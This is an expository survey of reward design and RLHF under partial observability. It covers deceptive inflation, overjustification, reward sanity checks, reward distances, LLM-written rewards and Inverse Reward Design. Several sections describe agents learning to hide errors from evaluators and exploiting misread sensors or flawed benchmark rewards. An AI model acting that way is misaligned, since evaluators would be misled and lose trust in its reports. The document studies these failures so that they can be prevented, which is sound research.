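- A policy shows **overjustification** if its average underestimate is lower than the reference policy's but so is its true average return. It gives the evaluator a fairer picture, at a cost that isn't worth paying.

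Deceptive inflation, as defined here, does not require intent to deceive. The paper illustrates overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan the next steps. Spending the full hour on past work would leave the adviser better informed but waste most of the meeting.

The main theorem is that RLHF produces at least one of these failures whenever the evaluator's limited view leads it to the wrong policy. More exactly, let π* be a policy with the highest true return and π' a policy with the highest estimated return. Assume each trajectory always produces the same readings, π* does not have the highest estimated return, and π' does not have the highest true return. Then π' shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

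The proof is short. For every trajectory, the estimate minus the true return equals E⁺ − E⁻. Averaged over a policy's trajectories, this gives

estimated return − true return = average overestimate − average underestimate.

Going from π* to π' raises the estimated return and lowers the true return, so the left side goes up. The right side must go up too, so the average overestimate rises or the average underestimate falls. π' meets the definition of deceptive inflation if the overestimate rises, and of overjustification if the underestimate falls.

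The theorem does not quantify the errors, and it assumes unlimited choices and an agent that finds the best policy. There is some evidence from real people, though. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

### An agent that installs software

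Lang and colleagues give an example in which an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards. The CUDA installation sometimes fails, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages, and it can also stop after installing the driver.

After a hidden failure, the log shows a successful driver installation and nothing else, exactly as if the agent had stopped. Suppose that the evaluator considers the two explanations equally likely. The returns below include a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure:

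| What happens | What the log shows | True return | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Driver and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error logged | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Driver installed | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stops after the driver | Driver installed | 1 | −2 |

The estimate in the last two rows is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. In general, the estimate is 1 − 6q, where q is the evaluator's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure.

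The next table compares the agent's three options in two situations. In one, CUDA installs half the time and q is 0.5. In the other, it installs one time in ten and q is 0.9.

| Policy | True return (50% success, q = 0.5) | Estimated return | True return (10% success, q = 0.9) | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
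| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

When a CUDA installation succeeds half the time, the best policy is to try it and log any errors, but RLHF teaches the agent to hide them, a behaviour called deceptive inflation. The average overestimate is 1.5 for the policy that hides errors and 0 for the honest policy.

A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. Hiding a failure looks better than logging it only if 1 − 6q > −4, so the agent has no reason to hide failures once q is above 5/6. In simulations, trained agents switched policies exactly where the formula predicted.

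The evaluator's suspicion does harm in the other situation, where CUDA will probably fail and the agent should stop after installing the driver. The evaluator would take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. This leads to overjustification, in which the agent tries the nearly hopeless CUDA installation with full logging to show that it is hiding nothing.

Standard RLHF can't teach the agent to stop, whatever the evaluator believes about the short log. If the agent hides errors, the log either shows a success or is identical to the log it would produce by stopping. Hiding errors therefore looks better than stopping as long as CUDA has any chance of installing, even though stopping is the right choice whenever that chance is below one third.

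### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

If the designer knows what the evaluator believes after each set of sensor readings, the learning procedure can search for a return function whose expected value under those beliefs explains the evaluator's choices. The procedure therefore attributes a favourable judgement to what the evaluator thought had happened. The agent's own beliefs can also serve as a basis for reward, but this procedure does not use them.

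The correction does not always determine the intended return. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function fits the choices exactly when it has the form

G + G' + c,

where G is the intended return and c is a constant. G' can be any return function that adds up rewards on single states and has an expected value of 0 under the evaluator's belief, for every possible set of readings. If the only such G' is 0, the choices determine the intended return up to a constant, and so determine which policies are best. Otherwise ambiguity remains, and no amount of feedback from this evaluator will remove it.

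In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. Suppose the evaluator considers both equally likely. Both are worth 11, but the feedback would be the same if a success were worth 1 with logging and 21 with suppressed errors. With those values and a 50% success rate, hiding errors would have an expected return of 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8, compared with −1.5 for logging them. A procedure that knew the evaluator's beliefs perfectly could still pick this return function and train the agent to hide errors.

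A similar example has no ambiguity. The agent installs Python, then either stops or tries to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as stopping after Python. The agent can also choose a detailed log, which the evaluator dislikes. Compared with stopping, a successful installation adds 5 to the reward and a failed one subtracts 1. Using the detailed log for a success subtracts 1. If NumPy installs half the time, trying to install it with the default log is best. But if the evaluator sees no error and thinks there is only a 10% chance that NumPy was installed, standard RLHF teaches the agent to produce the detailed log. If the evaluator thinks the chance is 90%, the agent learns to stop after Python and gets credit for an installation it never tried.

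In this example, the learning procedure can work out the value of a silent success from trajectories that the evaluator never confuses:

1. It compares an agent that does nothing with one that tries NumPy without Python and visibly fails. The difference is the cost of a failure.
2. It adds this cost back to the value of a trajectory in which Python installs and NumPy visibly fails. The result is the value of stopping after Python.
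3. The evaluator's estimate for the short log is a known mixture of that value and the value of a silent success. The only unknown left is the silent success.

The last step works only if the evaluator gives both explanations some probability.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on two versions of each example, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. The standard procedure learned the wrong policy in all four versions. The corrected procedure learned the right one in both NumPy versions and in the CUDA version where the agent should stop. In the other CUDA version, the agent still hid its errors. The feedback was ambiguous in both CUDA versions, so they attribute the one success to luck. They also construct a case in which some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ignoring the evaluator's partial view would.

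### When nobody knows what the evaluator believes

Designers rarely know these beliefs, which differ from person to person and depend on what each person expects of the agent. The paper's partial answer to this objection is that, if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. But nobody watching a video assigns probabilities to complete sequences of states, so it is not clear what the designer should approximate.

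Lang and Forré therefore replace trajectories with features. The evaluator cares about a limited number of features and has a belief about how strongly each is present. The return is the sum of each feature's true strength multiplied by its reward. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, but with the believed strengths. The main analysis assumes numerical ratings, which are simpler than choices.

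One of its examples is a human evaluator who rates computer code and sometimes misses security vulnerabilities. If the evaluator notices none of the vulnerabilities in the samples, the ratings contain no information about how the evaluator values them. A reward function that gives the agent positive reward for writing vulnerabilities then fits the ratings as well as one that penalises them.

A single vulnerability that the evaluator notices can solve this. Suppose two programs are alike except that the evaluator notices the vulnerability in the first and misses it in the second, and so rates the first −3 and the second 2. A vulnerability is therefore worth −5, and the second program is also worth −3. The evaluator never has to find the second program's vulnerability, but the learning procedure has to know that the evaluator missed it.

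In general, the ratings determine the return if the true features of every possible trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed were present in the samples. The evaluator must therefore sometimes notice each flaw that might occur.

Knowledge about the task can make up for missing samples. Lang and Forré simplify the robot hand to a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, which the evaluator sees only from below. Two situations that differ only in having top and bottom swapped look the same to the evaluator. If each could have its own reward, the procedure could raise one reward by 1 and lower the other by 1 without changing any rating. This ambiguity disappears if the designer knows that only pressing can be rewarded and that the orientation of the scene doesn't matter.

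The designer may not know the evaluator's features either, so Lang and Forré suggest borrowing them from a large pretrained model. One copy of the model gets only what the evaluator saw, and a program finds weights for its internal features that reproduce the ratings. Another copy gets the full trajectory, and the same weights turn its features into a reward. With the robot hand, the first copy would get the evaluator's video and might represent "object grasped" at a strength of 0.8. The second would also get the object's position and would represent the same feature at 0. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model can get information that the evaluator lacked, so it may learn to give a high score to an empty hand in front of an object.

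For this to work, the first copy has to make the same mistakes as the evaluator. This is fairly easy if the evaluator only lacked information, because the designer can withhold the same information from the model. It is harder if the evaluator lacked expertise. The paper proposes instructing the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. But an instruction might change the model's answers without changing its internal features, and the paper reports no experiments.

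### Evaluators who learn

The model also treats the evaluator's beliefs as fixed, but an evaluator who discovers a hidden error will be more suspicious of the next short log. Feedback from before and after the discovery then reflects different beliefs, so a correction that uses a single value of q will be wrong for some of it.

Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about the environment. An evaluator who knows that the agent always tries CUDA and hides errors will take a short log to mean a failure and value it at −5. The estimated return of hiding errors then falls from 4.5 to its true value of 3.0, below the 3.5 for logging them. But the same log is worth 1 if it comes from an agent that always stops after the driver. The evaluator would therefore have to know which policy produced each log, and training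 keeps changing the policy.

Recent theory covers parts of this problem. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analyse how errors in the learning program's beliefs, not the evaluator's, carry over into rewards learned from preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still finding out what is best, such as someone trying different kinds of film. A program sees the person's choices and has to infer the rewards behind them.

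What the program can infer depends on how the person learns. If the person's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero, the program can do almost as well by copying their latest choice. In the simplest setting, with rewards between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most 1 more than the bound on the person's own. But the program may never find out how much better one option is than another, because someone who has settled on thrillers reveals only that they like thrillers most. The program can recover the sizes of the rewards, up to a constant, if the person's choices remain Boltzmann-rational and their reward estimates converge to the truth. With β = 1, someone who ends up choosing thrillers three times as often as comedies values thrillers about 1.1 points more (the natural logarithm of 3).

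These results concern a person's own actions, not comparisons between clips. They also assume the person receives the true reward after every choice, whereas an evaluator watching the robot hand on video may never find out that it was empty.

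## Checking a reward specification

Designers have to check whether a reward expresses the task, whether it comes from a formula or from people's judgements. They usually train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, change the reward and train again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars. Eight of the research teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way.

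Trial and error catches gross mistakes, such as a car that drives in circles. But each test requires a training run, and the result depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Knox and colleagues also object that the designer changes the definition of the task to suit one attempt at solving it. They make exceptions for tuning a separate shaping reward and for correcting the reward when an agent's behaviour has shown the designer that they wanted something else.

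### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, most of which need no training. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

1. Does the reward pay for a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of for results? If so, the designer needs a guarantee that the payments do no harm, such as the one for potential-based shaping.
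2. If everyone agrees that one trajectory is better than another, does it have the higher return?
3. How many crashes would the reward tolerate?
4. Do trained agents have a bad habit that the reward encourages?
5. Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters, such as the passengers' comfort?
6. Does it count one outcome twice, for example as a collision and again as a repair bill?
7. Did the designer tune it by trial and error?
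8. Does the published description leave out the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions for ending an episode?

Of the 19 papers on autonomous driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly included rewards for particular ways of driving. The review examined eight of those 13 in detail, and none of the eight kept these rewards separate from the reward for the task.

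The fourth suggested check is to take a trajectory with a bad habit and change it only enough to remove the habit. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the habit.

#### A crash worth 501 points

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine papers, and in seven of them the car that crashed had the higher return.

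One of the seven is the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. Its reward for each step is

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo,

where Δd is the progress in metres and Δv the change in speed in km/h. Δc is the change in collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in the share of the car that is on the pavement and in the opposite lane. The table assumes a route of 1 km and no discounting. The episode ends after six minutes, the time a car needs for the route at 10 km/h. The slow trip is an added example, and the other returns are those of Knox and colleagues.

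| Trip | Progress | Speed | Damage | Wrong lane | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely at 60 km/h | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway at 60 km/h | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Drives safely at 4 km/h until time runs out | 400 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The crash beats both the slow trip and the parked car. Wrecking the car completely loses as much reward as driving 0.02 millimetres less.

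#### How much risk the reward accepts

Raising the penalty until the crash comes last is not enough, because a car that usually arrives could still earn more than a parked one. The third check finds the share of successful trips, p, at which driving and parking are worth the same:

p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes) = G(parked).

One of the two papers that passed the second check gives a car 1 for crossing an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. The returns are 0.8 for crossing, −10.1 for crashing and −1 for waiting until time runs out, so p is 9.1/10.9, or 0.83, and driving is better than waiting if the car crashes in fewer than about one crossing in six. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 would do at least as well by driving as by not driving.

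If the designer of the CARLA reward wanted to accept no more than one crash per 100,000 successful trips, the crash penalty would have to be about 100,000 × 1,003, or 100 million. An agent that has barely learned to steer would then do best to stay parked, so it might never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value during training. Some training programs also clip every reward to a fixed range, which can shrink a large penalty without the designer noticing. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of a million for a collision counts no more than a reward of 1 for arriving.

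### How experts go wrong

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 30 people designed a reward. Most were graduate students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or taken a course on it. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to go without hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

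For 53% of participants, the final reward failed in at least one layout, meaning that its best policy was not the best policy for the task. 83% of the rewards were right when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% were when they were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues found that the main cause was a habit of grading each situation separately, which 83% of participants showed. One participant chose these numbers:

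| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best situation has the highest number and the worst has the lowest, but the agent maximises the sum. Suppose that the food is nine steps from the water. The agent walks to the food, eats about ten times before it gets thirsty, and walks back hungry and thirsty. This brings

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

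over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. If the agent stays at the water and keeps drinking, it gets about 0.3 per step and never eats. Only 30% of participants remarked that rewards add up over time.

The study also tested whether participants had fitted their rewards to one algorithm. The researchers trained agents with three standard algorithms on every reward that a participant had tried. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. Some of these differences may be minor, because the required margin was only about four extra steps without hunger per episode. But one participant's discarded reward gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode, while the submitted one gave 0.2 with the same algorithm.

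A larger experiment without participants gave a similar result. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did during training, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they compared four algorithms on 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The scores cover all of training, so they partly measure how fast the agents learned. Still, a designer who keeps the reward that works best mostly learns which reward suits the current algorithm. The experiments used only this one task.

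### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the second sanity check into a score that needs neither training nor a known correct reward. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and a program calculates which trajectory in each pair has the higher return. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

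where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the returns agree and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs with equal returns between which the person does have a preference, and Y counts the reverse. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

With 8 agreeing pairs, 2 disagreeing pairs and no ties, the score is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If the returns were tied in those two pairs instead, the score would be 8/√(10 × 8) = 0.89.

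The person can also compare gambles. Suppose that a safe arrival has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, which ranks the three outcomes correctly. A car that arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the parked car's. Someone who would rather leave the car parked disagrees with the returns on one of the six pairs that the gamble and the three outcomes form, and agrees on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A disagreement about two safe trips of almost equal length would lower the score by the same amount, so the designer should also look at which pairs are wrong.

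Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged. So does potential-based shaping in runs that never end, provided all trajectories start the same way.

#### Does the score help designers?

In the 2025 paper, 11 practitioners chose between finished rewards for the task with food and water. They chose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they saw the score.

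In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the weights of eight reward features for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers had picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see the returns that their weights gave to the trajectories, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient and in 20% if not.

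The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test), but the sample is very small. In a group of five, an average of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20 essentially means that one designer's agents always landed on the pad and the other four designers' agents never did. If one more designer's agents had always landed there, the group's average would have doubled.

Participants still changed their weights 44 times on average with the score, compared with 50 times without it, so the researchers also had a program adjust the weights to raise a smooth version of the score. Using the same 148 pairs, the program reached a landing rate of 70%, about as good as the participants who saw the score. The standard method of learning from preferences reached 50%, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

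### Distances between reward functions

A designer who already has a correct reward can compare a new one with it directly. This is common in research, where a simulator often supplies the correct reward, and it can also help a designer who wants to simplify a reward that works.

Subtracting one reward from the other is misleading. Paying 1 for every step with the box in the bin looks very different from paying 1 when it goes in and −1 when it comes out, yet the two rules rank all policies in the same order. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that allows for this. As *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes it out, the program first replaces each reward r with

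C(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + E[γr(s', A, S') − r(s, A, S') − γr(S, A, S')],

where E is the average over random states S and S' and a random action A. Any potential-based shaping in r cancels out. The program then calculates the correlation ρ between the two results, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

For the bin, with two states, all four transitions equally likely and γ = 0.9, the replaced rewards are:

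| Transition | 1 per step in the bin | 1 per entry, −1 per exit | 1 per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box goes in | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Box stays in | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.225 |
| Box comes out | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.225 |
| Box stays out | −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.275 |

Each value in the middle column is a tenth of the value to its left, so the distance between those two rules is 0. The rule that rewards only entries, which favours moving the box in and out, has a correlation of 0.10 with each of the other two rules and a distance of 0.67 from each.

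In experiments, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* found that the distance between a learned reward and the correct one predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward would do, even in new environments, but the distance has two weaknesses.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change EPIC's result. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists this among the changes that leave the best policy the same, but Knox points out that it is harmless only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. Suppose the robot gets −1 per step until it delivers the box, which ends the attempt. Adding 2 makes the reward 1 per step, so the robot does best by never delivering the box.

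EPIC also draws s and s' independently, so it includes transitions that can never happen. Two rewards can agree on many impossible transitions, such as a box jumping across the room, and disagree on the few that matter. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type can guarantee a limit on how much worse an agent will do under the correct reward. The distances it introduces use the environment's transition probabilities and do provide this guarantee. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a STARC distance near 0 means that the two rewards rank policies in almost the same order, and a distance near 1 means almost the opposite order. Nearly all pairs of rewards are close to 0.5.

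### Why a low test error is not enough

Designers who train a model to recognise success usually measure its error on attempts not used in training. Suppose they test the reward program for the bin on 10,000 attempts by a half-trained robot. In 50 of these, the arm presses on the weight pad and the program wrongly gives a reward. The program classifies all the others correctly. The error rate is 0.5%, but it would be 100% on attempts by a robot that had learned to press the pad every time.

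An average error limits the error on a particular behaviour only if that behaviour is common in the test. If the average error is ε and the behaviour makes up a share q of the attempts, the error on that behaviour can be as high as ε/q. For the pressing arm this is 0.005/0.005 = 1, so the program could be wrong on every one of those attempts and still get the same test result.

A limit on the largest error would give a real guarantee. As with approximate groupings of states, an error of at most ε on every transition changes any policy's return by at most ε/(1 − γ). The policy that training selects may look better than it is by that amount, and the truly best policy may look worse than it is by the same amount. The designer therefore loses at most

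2ε / (1 − γ),

which is 0.4 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95. But no test on a sample can establish the largest error over all transitions, including those that nobody has seen.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient has the same limitation because it covers only the trajectories in the sample. For the lunar lander, Muslimani and colleagues took clips from agents trained on several different rewards, which makes the sample more likely to include odd behaviour. *CriticHack* goes further by checking visual rewards for each type of failure separately before training.

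### Rewards written by beginners

Researchers often assume that people without training in AI find it easier to state a goal than to write a reward. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this with 15 people recruited online. Participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car, then specified what they had seen, both as a goal and as a reward. They stated the goal by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, and wrote the reward by filling in a table of points for facts and actions.

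About 47% of the rewards were correct, compared with 18% of the goals. A reward was correct if the best behaviour under it matched the video. Many people had ticked facts that were true only partway through the video, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later puts down. When new videos showed which facts became false, 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct. In another version, where participants gave points for facts alone, both figures were 67%.

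Participants took 149 seconds on average to write a reward and 82 to write a goal, and most preferred goals. Rani and colleagues call the results preliminary. The tasks had only six or seven facts and no randomness, and the computer always had the correct value of every fact, so participants never had to consider a faulty sensor.

### Rewards written and revised by language models

A language model can also write the reward and revise it after seeing how an agent trained on it behaves. In one example from *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and completed the task in about 5% of episodes.

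A program runs a short training trial and raises an alarm if the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. A language model then rewrites the reward. Success rose from 58% with the first reward to 98% after revision on a task with a key, and from 31% to 87% on a similar task in a corridor.

The alarms explain only part of this. The researchers tried giving the model less information:

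| What the language model received for the revision | Key and door | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Training results, a list of common mistakes and alarms | 98% | 87% |
| Training results and the list | 88% | 71% |
| Training results only | 69% | 12% |

The list appears to matter most, although its benefit was statistically clear only in the corridor. When each of three language models had the list and a full description of the environment before writing its first reward, revision no longer brought a clear improvement with any of them. The full description also eliminated detectable coding errors, such as invalid action numbers. The alarm was sometimes wrong. In a test with only three runs, switching it off raised success in the corridor from 71% to 100%, apparently because it had prompted the model to rewrite rewards that were working.

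*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods for this kind of repeated redesign and tests 30 of the design choices in such methods. Only four clearly helped, all of them simple, such as giving the language model a summary of the feedback. The selection step matters because the first drafts vary so much. In one round, a model wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot to press a button, and the trained robots' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

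Most of these methods select rewards by a benchmark's own score, so they inherit its faults. Two of the researchers watched clips of trained robots and rated whether each had done its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark for simple manipulation, but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. These correlations are uncertain because there were only two raters. In the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written policies that hop while facing backwards or rock in place earned about as much, though rocking in place is clearly not walking. The benchmark's reward would therefore fail the second sanity check.

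### Which checks can find a misread sensor

Many of these checks assume that the features are measured correctly and test only the numbers assigned to them. In the CARLA example, the designer assumes that the program will detect crashes correctly. The comparison shows that the penalty is too small, but it would give the same result if the collision sensor were broken.

To find a misread sensor, a check has to compare payments based on actual readings with what happened according to some other source. For the pad that pays for a pressing arm, the checks differ as follows:

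| Check | Can it reveal the error? |
|---|---|
| Compare the returns of imagined trajectories | No, because the designer simply assumes which ones count as deliveries |
| Compare the returns of recorded attempts | Yes, if an attempt includes a press and someone saw it |
| Calculate the acceptable risk, or look for double counting | No |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Yes, if the clips include presses and show the arm |
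| Distance to a correct reward | Yes, if the correct reward uses the true state and the sample includes presses |
| Compare reward with success rate | Yes, if something other than the pad measures success |
| Train with several algorithms | Only if an agent learns to press and someone notices |

This error produces a recognisable pattern in the coefficient. Suppose a person compares ten pairs of clips, and the returns agree with the person's choice in eight. Each of the other two pairs contains a delivery and a press, both with a return of 1. The score is 0.89, as in the earlier example with two ties. Changing the weight for "delivered" changes both returns equally, so the ties remain. If no choice of weights brings the score to 1, the designer should suspect a missing or misread feature, though the person may also have made inconsistent choices. The lunar lander study could not test this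 use because it assumed that its eight features were sufficient.

The other source used to check the reward must also show what the sensor misses. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a model that scored success from video also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result. The researchers discovered this by watching the clips, and rendered them again from a better angle. Another robot, which learned to scratch a patient's arm, had a problem that watching would not have revealed. It scored well on the benchmark, but the simulator's force readings showed that it had at one point pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

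## Correcting a reward specification

Editing the reward by hand after a failed check corrects only the errors that someone noticed. The reward may still be wrong in untested situations, and an agent that optimizes it as written will act on those errors too.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an agent that does not take its reward literally. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target quickly but avoid grass where possible. Its designer, Alice, has only grass and dirt in mind, and her reward works well on maps with both. Later the robot comes to a field of lava. Alice's reward includes no penalty for lava, so if the robot takes the reward literally, it drives in.

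Her reward is good evidence of what she thinks about grass, because a different weight for grass could have changed the robot's route on her maps. But it isn't evidence of what she thinks about lava, because the robot would have taken the same routes whatever weight she gave lava.

To express this as a formula, let φ be a list of a trajectory's features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and let the return be the weighted sum w·φ. Alice writes the weights w̃, and φ̃ stands for the average features of the behaviour that they produce on her maps. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour on those maps is good by her true weights w*:

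P(w̃ | w*) ∝ e^(β w*·φ̃),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true weights:

P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees Alice's reward. Z(w) is the sum of e^(β w·φ) over all the rewards she could have written, using the features φ that each would have led to. Without dividing by Z(w), a candidate w that gave high returns to every route would look likely whatever Alice wrote.

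Some invented figures show the effect. On Alice's map, the robot can reach the target over 6 cells of dirt or 4 cells of grass, and her reward sends it over the dirt. Assume that she could have written only one other reward, which would have sent it over the grass, and that β is 0.5. Four candidates for her true weights are equally likely at first:

| True reward per cell (dirt, grass, lava) | Return over dirt | Return over grass | Probability given Alice's reward |
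|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, 0 (as written) | −6 | −12 | 30% |
| −1, −3, −100 | −6 | −12 | 30% |
| −1, −3, +100 | −6 | −12 | 30% |
| −1, −1, 0 | −6 | −4 | 9% |

The last candidate becomes less likely because, if it were correct, Alice would have done better to write the other reward. The other three remain equally likely, although they assign completely different rewards to lava.

On a new map, the direct route crosses 3 cells of dirt and 1 of lava, and a detour crosses 10 cells of dirt. Under the written reward, the direct route is better, at −3 against −10. Averaging over the candidates does not change this, because +100 and −100 for lava cancel out. The robot therefore plans for the worst case among the likely candidates, which is −103 for the direct route and −10 for the detour, so it goes around the lava.

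The same caution would keep the robot away from a pot of gold that Alice hadn't thought of. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer about such cases to be an important part of the solution. The worst case also depends on what counts as zero. If the robot sets one route's return to 0 under every candidate reward, it will take that route unless the other is better under all of them. In the researchers' preliminary tests, measuring returns against the average behaviour on the training map worked best.

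#### Two sensors that stop agreeing

In one of their simulations, a robot identifies terrain with two sensors that always agree on the training map. On the new map, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that takes its reward literally may head for the lava. The cautious robot has no evidence about which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so it goes to a cell that both sensors identify as the target.

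The same approach could apply to the bin. If the pad and the camera agreed in every setting the designer considered, a reward based on either one would explain the designer's choice equally well. A robot that plans for the worst case would then try to make both indicate a delivery, so it would not press on the pad.

In a harder version, the robot got 50 numbers for each cell instead of the name of the terrain, and the designer had no label for lava. The robot still avoided lava when the reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because lava could then get the same label as the target. Turning readings into labels too early can therefore discard the information that would have made the robot cautious.

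The method assumes that the written reward works well in the settings the designer considered. If the robot had already learned to press on the pad in those settings, the formula would treat the pressing as evidence that the designer wanted it. The method also assumes that the true reward is close to one of the candidates. It has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, which is slow in complex environments.

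### Choosing settings for the designer to look at

A cautious robot avoids the lava but never finds out what Alice thinks of it. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same formula to decide what to ask. Their program repeats four steps:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the current settings.
2. The program updates its belief about the true reward.
3. It draws a random sample of new settings and estimates how much the designer's response to each would reduce its uncertainty.
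4. It shows the designer the most informative one, and the designer revises the reward.

In Alice's case, the program would learn about lava from a map with a short route over it, because the best route would differ between the candidates. It would learn nothing about lava from another map of grass and dirt. But it can propose a map with lava only if lava occurs somewhere in its collection of settings.

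He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance to other cars. With simulated designers, settings chosen by the program led to better rewards than random settings or the most crowded ones. One informative setting was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

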